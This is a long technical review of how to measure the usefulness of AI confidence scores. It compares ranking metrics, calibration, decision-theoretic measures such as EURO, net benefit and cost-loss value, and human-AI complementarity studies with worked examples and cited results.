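When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence methods by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets. AURC's weighting could still suit someone who will accept only a few of the most confident answers. For uses like this, where some coverages are irrelevant, Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over only the relevant part of the coverage range.

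### How well does confidence rank errors?

In most recent tests, language models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones moderately well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results on factual questions, where AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. Liu and colleagues tested five decision models, which choose among fixed verdicts instead of writing text, and found average AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.73.

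A model's AUROC can depend heavily on when it states its confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence on mathematics problems before and after solving them, and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79. The gains were modest for factual recall, perhaps because writing out a remembered fact reveals less about whether it is right than working through a problem does.

Signals that rank well are often badly calibrated. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several signals on 10,705 answers from a small open model that was right 81% of the time. A probe ranked the answers best, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.22. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.07 but ranked answers barely better than chance. The stated confidence took eight distinct values,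 and a threshold of 0.5 accepted almost every answer.

The probe therefore resembles signal C and stated confidence resembles A, so recalibration could fix the probe but not stated confidence. The probe's Brier score was 0.16, about the same as that of a constant score equal to the overall accuracy. The probe's advantage may be limited to certain kinds of questions, though. Almost all the questions came from a single reading-comprehension test, and the probe's AUROC was only 0.62 on 164 questions about common misconceptions.

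Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found the same combination in five open models, using confidence scores computed from token probabilities. Average AUROC over seven tasks ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, while ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. The scores bunched near 0 and 1, so most thresholds between those extremes gave similar results. In one experiment, a model looked up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of correct answers, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

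Fine-tuning also improved both discrimination and calibration, raising average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 and cutting ECE from 0.16 to 0.03. This is evidence that improving one need not worsen the other, although *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes a persistent trade-off between them among the methods it tested. The fine-tuning data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks.

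Better calibration can also come with a worse ranking. Label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme probabilities, is a common remedy for overconfidence. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to their image classifier, AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.82.

When a signal's AUROC is between 0.70 and 0.85, using it to filter out errors can also discard many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, then withheld its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5%. This removed 52% of the correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

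These losses depend on the shape of the curve as well as on AUROC. Signal B has an AUROC of 0.83, and using it to cut the error rate from 20% to 5% means withholding 135 of the 800 right answers, or 17%. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their errors from their correct answers. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that withholding answers loses correct ones, since several of the AUROC figures come from older models such as GPT-4.

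### Errors made at high confidence

Many studies report how often a model is wrong while highly confident, but they divide by different totals. For signal B, 35 errors have a score of at least 0.9. These are 17.5% of all errors, 5% of the answers that score at least 0.9, and 3.5% of all answers.

Liu and colleagues report the share of each model's errors that had a confidence of at least 0.9. The share was 69% for the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol, 47% for gpt-6-luna, and between 10% and 30% for the other four models. The gpt-6-sol figure is high partly because the model gave 88% of all its verdicts that much confidence.

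*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) instead divides the number of high-confidence errors by all cases, which gives the generalised risk at a fixed threshold. Meta AI was wrong with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 31.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0%, and ChatGPT in 6.7%. This rate falls when a system makes fewer errors as well as when it reports lower confidence. ChatGPT had the highest average confidence of the three on the cases about modern statutes, so its low rate probably reflects fewer errors rather than more cautious scores.

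Selective risk is the number of errors among high-confidence answers divided by the number of those answers. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a decision model called Jev made 6 errors among 819 Portuguese answers with a confidence of 0.97 or more. Its selective risk was therefore under 1%, lower than the scores imply, but a user who treats 97% as certainty will still accept those six errors.

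All three figures depend on the scores themselves, not just their order. C has the same AUROC as B, but all of its scores are above 0.9, so all 200 of its errors count as highly confident. The figures also depend on how researchers mark the answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a provisional re-marking reduced the number of wrong answers, and the share of wrong answers with confidence above 80 fell to about 50%.

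### When these measures fit

AUROC, AURC and AUGRC depend only on the order of the scores. They summarise performance over every threshold, although a system in use normally has just one. They also do not penalise withholding an answer, so a system that withholds every answer has a generalised risk of zero.

These assumptions suit automatic abstention. Suppose a search engine shows an AI-written answer above its usual results only when confidence is high. Engineers can choose the threshold from past data, so the scores only need to be in the right order. A user who gets no AI answer still has the usual results and loses little. Averaging over thresholds also makes sense for researchers comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold.

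The assumption about withheld cases fails when a person has to handle them. Alves and Vermeersch propose a system that sends answers below a threshold to human reviewers, whose time is limited. At a threshold of 0.5, 95% of the answers their probe let through were right. But the system would send about 35% of all answers to reviewers, and more than half of those would be right. Selective risk covers only the answers the system lets through, so it doesn't measure the reviewers' work.

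*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* reports figures closer to what such a team needs to know: the share of cases that proceed without review, their accuracy, the share of errors that review would catch, and the share that would escape. For signal B with a threshold of 0.9, 70% of cases would proceed without review, and 95% of those would be correct. Review would catch 82.5% of all errors, and the other 17.5% would escape. A manager can use the share that proceeds to estimate the reviewers' workload, but still has to decide whether the errors caught are worth the time.

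The assumption about order fails when a person sees the scores directly. Someone reading a single answer with a score of 0.92 has nothing to rank it against, so they have to interpret the number itself. An experienced user of signal C may have learned that 0.92 is a bad sign, but a new user would probably accept the answer.

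## How is a signal's value to a decision calculated?

Whether a score of 0.92 is high enough to accept an answer depends on how much a mistake would harm the user and how much work it takes to check the answer. Anyone who knows both can work out which answers to accept, and then how much work the signal saves.

### From four payoffs to a threshold

A user who can accept or check an answer faces four possible outcomes, since the answer may be right or wrong in either case. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, derive the decision threshold by comparing the average payoff of the two actions. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the averages are:

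Accept: p × (payoff of accepting a right answer) + (1 − p) × (payoff of accepting a wrong one)

Check: p × (payoff of checking a right answer) + (1 − p) × (payoff of checking a wrong one)

Let R be the amount a user gains by accepting a right answer instead of checking it, and W the amount a user gains by checking a wrong answer instead of accepting it. Rearranging the two averages shows that accepting is better whenever

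p > W ÷ (R + W)

In the example of the 1,000 answers, a check takes 1 minute and an uncaught error wastes 10 minutes. Checking a wrong answer therefore saves 9 minutes, and accepting a right one saves 1 minute. The threshold is 9 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.90.

The formula also covers checks that sometimes fail. If a check catches only half of all errors, checking a wrong answer takes 6 minutes on average (1 for the check and 5 for the errors it misses), so W falls from 9 to 4. The threshold drops to 0.80, so an unreliable check is worth making less often.

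The threshold depends only on the ratio of R to W. A user whose checks take an hour and who loses ten hours to each error has the same threshold of 0.90, but has 60 times as much to gain from a good signal.

### The value of information

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines a signal's value of information as the lowest expected loss without the signal minus the lowest expected loss with it. This value can't be negative, since a user can always ignore the signal.

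Without a signal, the user has to treat all 1,000 answers alike. Accepting them all loses 2,000 minutes to errors and checking them all takes 1,000, so checking everything is best. With signal B, the user accepts the 700 answers scored 0.95 and checks the 300 scored 0.45. The 35 errors among the accepted answers lose 350 minutes and the checks take 300. The total is 650 minutes, so B's value of information is the 350 minutes saved. With a perfect signal, the user would check only the 200 wrong answers, which would take 200 minutes, so its value is 800 minutes. Signal A has no value because it scores every answer 0.80, which is below the threshold, so the user still checks everything.

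These 350 minutes come to 21 seconds for each of the 1,000 answers, so a user who spends longer than that thinking about each of B's scores would do better to ignore them.

C's value of information is also 350 minutes, because a user who has learned what its scores mean spends 650 minutes, as with B. A user who takes the scores at face value still spends 2,000 minutes. Value of information assumes that the user knows what each score means. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) makes this assumption explicit by defining the value for an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each signal occurs with each outcome.

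The value also depends on how much time the user loses to an uncaught error compared with the time a check takes. If each uncaught error loses the user 30 minutes, the 35 errors in the safer group would lose 1,050 minutes, while checking that group takes only 700, so the user checks everything with or without B. If each error loses the user 1.5 minutes, the 165 errors in the riskier group would lose about 248 minutes, while checking that group takes 300, so the user checks nothing with or without B.

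| Cost of an uncaught error | Decision threshold | Best policy without a signal | Signal B | Signal C at face value | Perfect signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1,000 | 475 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 650 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 15 | 0.93 | 1,000 | 825 | 825 | 200 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 200 |

*All costs are in minutes, and a check always takes 1 minute.*

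A calibrated signal can help only if the user's threshold falls between two of its scores. For B, this happens when an error loses the user between about 1.8 and 20 minutes. B is most valuable at 5 minutes, where the threshold equals the AI's overall accuracy and, for a user without a signal, accepting everything is as good as checking everything.

C's column is less regular. When an error loses the user 15 minutes, the threshold of 0.93 falls between C's two scores, so a user who believes them still checks the right group and does as well as with B. When an error loses 10 minutes, believing the scores doubles the time the user loses. C's expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC are the same in every row, so neither measure reflects this difference.

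### EURO

Subramani and colleagues built a measure of this kind for language models and called it EURO, short for "expected utility renormalized by the oracle". It has a single parameter, the risk level u, which is simply the decision threshold. They get from four payoffs to one parameter in two steps. When two signals score the same set of answers, the number of right and wrong answers is fixed, so only the differences R and W can affect the comparison. Dividing both by their sum leaves weights of 1 − u and u:

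EURO(u) = [(1 − u) × right answers accepted + u × wrong answers checked] ÷ [(1 − u) × all right answers + u × all wrong answers]

At a risk level of 0.9, the denominator in the example is 0.1 × 800 + 0.9 × 200 = 260. With B, the user accepts 665 right answers and checks 165 wrong ones, so the numerator is 0.1 × 665 + 0.9 × 165 = 215 and the result is about 0.83. Checking everything gives 180 ÷ 260, or 0.69, and taking C at face value gives 80 ÷ 260, or 0.31.

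The oracle, a signal that leads the user to accept every right answer and check every wrong one, scores 1. The opposite signal, which leads the user to accept every wrong answer and check every right one, scores 0. Following it would take 2,800 minutes in the example. No sensible person would do so, so a large part of the scale is never used. Compared with checking everything, B cuts the user's work by 35%, but its EURO is only 0.14 higher.

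Subramani and colleagues compare signals without choosing a risk level by calculating the area under the curve of EURO against u. They illustrate this with four signals, which they call estimators, for a model that is right exactly half the time.

| Estimator | Confidence score | ECE | Area under the EURO curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Probabilistic oracle | 0.75 if right, 0.25 if wrong | 0.25 | 0.94 |
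| Base rate | always 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Noisy base rate | random, between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.73 |

The probabilistic oracle has the worst ECE of the four, while the base rate, a constant score like signal A's, has a perfect one. EURO ranks them correctly and also shows where the probabilistic oracle falls short. The oracle's EURO is 1 at a risk level of 0.5 but drops to 0.9 at a risk level of 0.9, because a score of 0.75 is then too low and the user never accepts an answer.

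The useless base rate still has an area of 0.75, which a reader could easily mistake for a good result. The problem is slightly worse for an AI that is right 80% of the time. Signal A's area is then 0.80, B's is 0.88, and C's is 0.77 if the user takes its scores at face value. Any report of the area under the EURO curve should therefore include the area for a constant score.

Subramani and colleagues used the measure to test signals from six small open models. On a task where the models had to call software tools, the models' token probabilities, recalibrated with a standard method, had a smooth ECE of 0.02 and an area of 0.78. The best signal from the models' activations had a worse smooth ECE (0.06) but a larger area (0.88). The recalibrated scores clustered around the models' overall accuracy, much like signal A.

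The comparison was less informative on a task of summarizing scientific papers. For risk levels above two thirds, all nine signals, including the raw token probabilities, had the same area, 0.92. A signal that rejects every answer also does well at high risk if most answers are bad, so this figure probably reflects the difficulty of the task more than the quality of the signals.

### Net benefit and decision curves

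Medical researchers had a similar measure long before EURO. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) wanted to judge disease-prediction models by their clinical consequences, without collecting more data than an ordinary accuracy test needs. They start from the chance of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, and infer from it how the patient weighs unnecessary treatment against a missed disease.

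*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold for a biopsy is a 10% risk, so the doctor must consider missing a cancer nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. At a 20% threshold, the ratio is four to one (*Extensions to decision curve analysis*, 2008).

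This ratio works as an exchange rate between true positives (treated patients who have the disease) and false positives (treated patients who don't). With a threshold of t and n patients in all:

Net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

For an error-prediction signal, a wrong answer corresponds to the disease and a check to the treatment. If a user accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.90, they check when the risk of error is above 10%, so t is 0.10 and nine unnecessary checks cancel out one caught error. With B, the user catches 165 errors and makes 135 unnecessary checks per 1,000 answers, for a net benefit of 0.165 − 0.135 ÷ 9 = 0.150. B is as good as a signal that catches 150 errors per 1,000 answers and never prompts an unnecessary check. Checking everything has a net benefit of 0.111, and checking nothing has a net benefit of 0.

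A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. A model is useful only at thresholds where its curve is above both lines. In a hypothetical study by Vickers and colleagues, 10% of men with a raised blood marker had aggressive cancer, and a prediction model was better than both policies except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. At those thresholds, the patient is so worried about cancer that doing a biopsy on everyone is better. At a threshold of 10%, using the model was equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing any cancers.

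Unlike the EURO scale, these two lines make a useless signal easy to recognise. They can also show that a signal is harmful. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (2023) describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one with better discrimination (an AUROC of 0.67, against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. Vickers and colleagues cite the same comparison as a case where using a model was worse than doing a biopsy on every man, because the model underestimated the risk. They illustrate the problem with a simple example in which every predicted risk is divided by ten. The AUROC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk is told that it is 4% and declines a biopsy.

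Recalibration can recover that kind of loss. In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) suggest adding a curve to the plot to show the net benefit the model would have at each threshold if its scores were perfectly calibrated. The gap between the two curves is the net benefit that recalibration alone could add. At a threshold of 10%, signal C has a net benefit of 0 when its scores are taken at face value and 0.150 after recalibration. This difference corresponds to the 1,350 minutes that the corrected scores save. Calibration Decision Loss measures the largest gap of this kind.

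### The cost-loss model

Weather forecasters have used an even simpler model since the early twentieth century. As Richardson (2003) explains in *Predictability and economic value*, a user can pay a cost C for protection against bad weather or risk a loss L if it comes. Protection is worthwhile whenever the chance of bad weather is greater than C ÷ L. In the example, checking is the protection and an uncaught error causes the loss, so C ÷ L is 1 ÷ 10 and the user should check whenever the chance of an error is above 0.10.

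Richardson measures a forecast's relative value as the share of a perfect forecast's savings that it achieves:

Relative value = (expense without a forecast − expense with it) ÷ (expense without a forecast − expense with a perfect forecast)

Without a forecast, the expense is that of always protecting or never protecting, whichever is lower. B's relative value is (1,000 − 650) ÷ (1,000 − 200), or 0.44.

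Relative value, EURO and net benefit rank signals in the same order at any single threshold, because all three express the user's total cost, each on a different scale with a different zero point.

| Signal and how the user treats it | Cost in minutes | Relative value | EURO at 0.9 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect signal | 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.200 |
| B, or C once the user has learned its meaning | 650 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.150 |
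| A, or no signal (check everything) | 1,000 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.111 |
| C at face value (accept everything) | 2,000 | −1.25 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Always-wrong signal | 2,800 | −2.25 | 0 | −0.089 |

Relative value is the easiest measure to interpret when deciding whether to use a signal at all, because any positive value is an improvement on having no signal and any negative value is a loss. However, it doesn't show the absolute size of the gain or loss, so a relative value of 0.44 could correspond to 350 minutes or 350 seconds.

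Richardson's results for five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in the winter of 2001–02 show how much one forecast's value can vary among users. A single yes-or-no forecast achieved up to 40% of the possible savings for users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3, but had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts were more valuable to every user, and useful to a much wider range of users, provided each user acted at their own threshold.

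The model assumes users care only about their average expense over many decisions. Richardson shows that the same formulas hold if utilities replace money. A user who is particularly averse to large losses will then take protective action at lower probabilities than C ÷ L. Someone who would lose their job over a single bad error might reasonably check answers with a score of 0.97, even though checking them takes more time on average than it saves.

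### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

The Brier score is an average of users' losses over every possible threshold, although its formula doesn't include those losses. Suppose a user with a threshold of t loses 2t by accepting a wrong answer and 2(1 − t) by checking a right one. If a right answer has a score of 0.95, users with thresholds below 0.95 accept it and lose nothing, and the rest check it unnecessarily. The average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is 0.0025. If the answer is wrong, everyone with a threshold below 0.95 accepts it, and the average loss is 0.9025. These are the squared differences that the Brier score assigns to the two cases, (1 − 0.95)² and (0 − 0.95)².

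*Technical Note: Towards ROC Curves in Cost Space* (2011) states the general result. A plot of this loss against the threshold is called a Brier curve, and the area under it is the Brier score. Millard and colleagues prove that Brier curves and decision curves give the same best model at any given threshold, since each curve can be computed from the other.

Allan Murphy published a version of this result for weather forecasts in 1966, according to Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014). The Brier skill score is the proportion by which a forecast improves on the Brier score of a constant forecast at the average rate. It equals the share of a perfect forecast's savings that a group of users would together achieve if they all faced the same loss and their cost-loss ratios were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Signal B has a Brier skill score of 1 − 0.1075 ÷ 0.16, or 0.33, so such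 a group would achieve about a third of the possible savings. Signal C, taken at face value, has a skill score of −0.09, so the group would be slightly better off without it.

When a model is right exactly half the time, the area under the EURO curve is 1 minus the Brier score. The four estimators have Brier scores of 0, 0.06, 0.25 and 0.27, so the Brier score ranks them in the same order as EURO does. The comparison is good evidence against ECE, but it gives no reason to prefer EURO's area to the Brier score. At other accuracies the two measures can differ, because EURO divides by the oracle's payoff at each risk level before averaging. EURO's advantage is the curve itself, which shows how useful a signal is at each level of risk.

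The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which is seldom realistic. Half of its weight goes to users with thresholds below 0.5, who would knowingly accept an answer that is more likely wrong than right. Richardson lists cost-loss ratios from studies of real decisions, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. If people who check AI answers have similar ratios, their confidence thresholds lie between about 0.87 and 0.99, and most of the Brier score's weight goes to thresholds they don't use.

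The Brier skill score can greatly understate a forecast's value to some users. For forecasts of heavy rain, Richardson found a score of only 0.06, although users with low cost-loss ratios could achieve up to about 60% of the possible savings. The ordinary Brier score assumes that users' cost-loss ratios are evenly spread. Rodwell (2020) proposed a User Brier Score that uses their actual distribution instead, and it equals the ordinary score when that distribution is even.

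A fair average over thresholds requires more than the right distribution of thresholds, because users with different thresholds may also have different amounts at stake. Millard and colleagues point out that the Brier score assumes the losses from a missed case and a false alarm add up to the same total at every threshold, while net benefit assumes that finding a true case is worth the same at every threshold. Neither assumption has to hold. In prostate screening, an older man loses fewer years of life to a missed cancer, on average, and is more likely to have complications from a biopsy. Both facts raise the threshold, but nothing keeps the total loss constant. Millard and colleagues therefore recommend basing the weights on the particular decision when averaging over thresholds is necessary.

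### When the costs are unknown

A company that offers an AI to the public can't know how much a mistake harms each user. *Decision curve analysis revisited* makes a similar point about medicine, where the ratio of the two harms is subjective and differs between doctors and between patients. Calibration and AUROC may therefore seem safer to report, because they can be calculated without estimates of harm.

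Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can act on a score without a threshold. If a model puts a patient's risk at 40% and no one can tell whether that is high or low, the model can't help anyone decide. This reply is strong for the user, who has to weigh the two mistakes somehow to choose, but it is less helpful to the company, which has to evaluate the signal before it knows who will use it.

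The company would do better to report the signal's value over a range of losses per uncaught error. Suppose its users lose between 5 and 15 minutes to each uncaught error. B would then save each of them between 175 and 525 minutes per 1,000 answers, so the company can recommend B without knowing each user's exact loss. B would not help users who lose 30 minutes, but it would not harm them either, because its scores are calibrated. C, taken at face value, helps only users who lose between 12.5 and 20 minutes, and it harms many of the others.

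Researchers should choose the range of thresholds before they see the results. Vickers and colleagues describe the common mistake of finding the thresholds where a model does best and then advising patients to use them. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026), a study of computer-aided diagnosis, avoids this. It plots net benefit for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 but draws conclusions only from the range it specified in advance, 0.05 to 0.30. At the bottom of that range, a missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at the top about 2.3 times as much. If different models do best in different parts of such a range, each model suits only some users.

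Using a range of possible losses doesn't solve every problem, because losses can also vary from one answer to the next. Suppose the 35 errors in B's safer group waste 30 minutes each, perhaps because the AI is most confident about routine facts that later work depends on. If the other 165 errors waste a little under 6 minutes each, the average is still 10. A user who follows B with the usual threshold of 0.90 now spends 1,350 minutes, while checking everything would take 1,000. B's scores are as accurate as before, and the user has the average loss right, but the signal fails because the errors it misses waste the most time. To detect this, an evaluator needs to record how much time each error would waste, as well as whether each answer was right.

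## Can a less accurate AI with better confidence scores help more?

The signals compared so far all describe the same 1,000 answers. Choosing between two AI systems is harder, because one may be right more often while the other is better at showing which of its answers are wrong.

Li and Steyvers (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that the less accurate system is sometimes the better choice. Their user has their own answer to every question and either keeps it or switches to the AI's, without checking whether either is right. A right final answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so the user's only goal is to be right as often as possible.

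### The model

Suppose the AI is right with probability θ. Its confidence scores for right answers come from one distribution and its scores for wrong answers from another. Both are bell curves once each score c is on the log-odds scale, logit(c) = ln(c ÷ (1 − c)). They have the same width σ, but the curve for right answers has a higher centre (μ₁) than the curve for wrong ones (μ₀). The separation between them is

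d = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ

and it determines the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. AUROCs of 0.50, 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99 correspond to separations of about 0, 1.0, 1.7 and 3.3, so the step from 0.89 to 0.99 nearly doubles the separation even though AUROC rises by only 0.10.

In the simplest version of the model, the user is right with the same probability h on every question. The user should follow the AI whenever its answer is more likely to be right than their own. Higher scores always mean higher accuracy in this model, so there is a single switch point c*:

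logit(c*) = (μ₀ + μ₁) ÷ 2 + σ² × [logit(h) − logit(θ)] ÷ (μ₁ − μ₀)

For example, suppose the two centres are −1 and 1, with a width of 1. If the AI is right 66% of the time and the user 55%, the switch point is a score of 0.44, where the AI is right 55% of the time. A user who read the scores as probabilities would only accept answers that scored at least 0.55, and so would reject some that were more likely to be right than their own.

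The user's accuracy after seeing the AI's answers is then

Combined accuracy = h × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)] ÷ d − d ÷ 2.

Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that score below the switch point, and Φ(r + d) is the same share for its wrong answers. The first square bracket is therefore how often users keep their own answer, and they are right in a fraction h of those cases. The last term is how often they follow the AI and it is right.

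If an AI has an accuracy of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.99, a user who is right 55% of the time rejects 4% of the AI's right answers and 93% of its wrong ones, or 34% of all its answers. The user gets 55% of those questions right, which adds 19 percentage points to total accuracy. Following the AI's right answers adds another 64, for a total of about 82% after rounding. At an AUROC of 0.76, the user rejects 17% of the right answers but only 51% of the wrong ones, and total accuracy is 71%.

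The formula contains no measure of calibration because, like the value of information, it assumes that the user knows what each score means.

### The dot experiment

Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people recruited online. In each trial, participants watched a three-second animation of moving dots in four colours, with 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others. They chose the most common colour and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence score, had a chance to revise their own answer, and finally saw the correct answer. Each participant did 100 trials with one of five AI assistants, whose accuracy and AUROC Li and Steyvers had set in advance.

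| AI accuracy | AUROC | Participants before advice | Participants after advice | Calculated from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

*The last column is a new calculation, not a result from the paper. It sets h to 0.55, the participants' average accuracy before advice.*

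Among the four assistants with an accuracy of 0.66, better discrimination raised participants' final accuracy by 11 points. The formula predicts 16, so people achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, so chance could easily move a group's average by two points. But participants fell short of the formula's prediction with all three of the more accurate assistants that had informative scores, and the shortfall grew as the AUROC rose.

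The real shortfall is probably larger, because the formula describes a user who is equally sure of every answer. Participants had some sense of which of their own answers were less reliable, and someone who uses that knowledge well should do better than the formula predicts.

The experiment also supports the main claim, because participants did better with the assistant that was right 55% of the time than with three of the four more accurate ones. After adjusting for whether each first answer was right, Li and Steyvers found that the odds of a right final answer with those three were 0.49, 0.56 and 0.74 times the odds with the less accurate assistant.

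The tie at 0.78 between the two assistants with an AUROC of 0.99 is weaker evidence, because the two groups started at different levels. The group whose assistant was 11 points more accurate started 4 points lower and improved by 25 points, compared with 21 for the other group, so the difference in AI accuracy may have mattered despite the tie. Li and Steyvers did not include this pair in their test.

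Confidence that tracks correctness also helped in a less artificial task. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a scripted AI that was right half the time and expressed high, medium or low confidence in words. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles where the AI was confident and right or unconfident and wrong, but by only 2 points where its confidence was misleading. The experiment compared puzzles, not two AI systems, so it doesn't directly test whether giving up accuracy for better discrimination helps.

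### When the user is near chance

A signal that exposes the AI's errors is useful only if the user can replace them with better answers. Li and Steyvers illustrate this with a user who is right 1% of the time. This user should follow the AI every time, so the final accuracy is the AI's accuracy, and discrimination makes no difference.

They describe this user as performing at chance, but chance in a task with four colours is 25%. With h at 0.25, the formula gives 0.66, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.73 for the four more accurate assistants. Discrimination still helps a little, because a guess is better than an answer that is almost certainly wrong, but only extremely good scores make a noticeable difference. The assistant with an accuracy of 0.55 now gives 0.64, worse than the more accurate assistant with useless scores.

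Users who score far above chance can still add little if the AI is much more accurate than they are. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, tested 33 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 95.1% of the time and had the highest AUROC, 0.806. According to the formula, a person who would score 55% alone adds less than a tenth of a point to the model's accuracy by knowing when to overrule it. A person who would score 90% alone adds about one point, bringing accuracy to 96.2%.

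### Learning what the scores mean

The model assumes that users are calibrated about their own answers and know how accurate the AI is at each confidence score. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that people don't meet these assumptions, and treat the formula as an upper limit.

Their participants had unusually good conditions for learning because they saw the right answer after every trial, which gave them 100 chances to learn what a score of 70 meant from that assistant. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 gave participants this kind of feedback. The typical study had 30 trials and no feedback.

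In the studies with feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone, and in the rest they tended to do worse. The difference is tentative, and because no study varied feedback within one experiment, something else about the studies could explain it. Still, many people who use AI at work find out late or never whether an answer was right. The dot experiment shows that people can learn to use a good signal when they get prompt feedback, but it doesn't show that they will use one without it.

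### When people and AI fail on the same questions

The formula also assumes that users are as accurate on the questions where the AI is unsure as on the rest. The dot task suits this assumption because every trial had the same mixture of dots, so none was designed to be harder than another. In other tasks, a question that is hard for the AI may also be hard for the person.

Suppose users are right 55% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time when the AI's score is below the switch point. Combined accuracy with the less accurate assistant then falls from 0.77 to 0.66, which is no better than always following the more accurate assistant, whose scores are useless.

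The drop may be smaller in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. People's individual answers were right 43.5% of the time overall, but 28.4% of the time on the questions where the model was least confident. Part of this 15-point drop arose because the low-confidence set contained more questions from a source that people found especially hard. If users in the dot example dropped by 15 points, from 55% to 40%, the less accurate assistant would give a combined accuracy of 0.70, still better than 0.66.

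The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions, compared with at least 13% if their errors had been independent. Software that chose between the two answers by confidence was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, a gain the study was too small to distinguish from zero.

Other tasks leave more room for people to help. When the task was to judge whether statements were factually accurate, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people were more accurate than the model when its confidence was low, but less accurate when it was high.

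In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers also tested their formula on real errors by combining people's labels for distorted photographs with those of 20 image classifiers. A statistical rule, not a person, picked the label more likely to be right. Across about 4,000 pairings of a person with a classifier, predicted and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.92. This is good evidence that the formula can be used to tell better pairings from worse ones. But a correlation can be high even if every prediction is too optimistic. The rule also had a record of how accurate each source was at each level of confidence, which users usually lack.

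### How good are real confidence scores?

Two of the five assistants had an AUROC of 0.99, far above what language models usually reach. Cacioli's 33 models ranged from 0.498 to 0.806. On mathematics problems, *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.69 for three commercial models, and 0.878 for a method trained to estimate confidence. On the deception questions used by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

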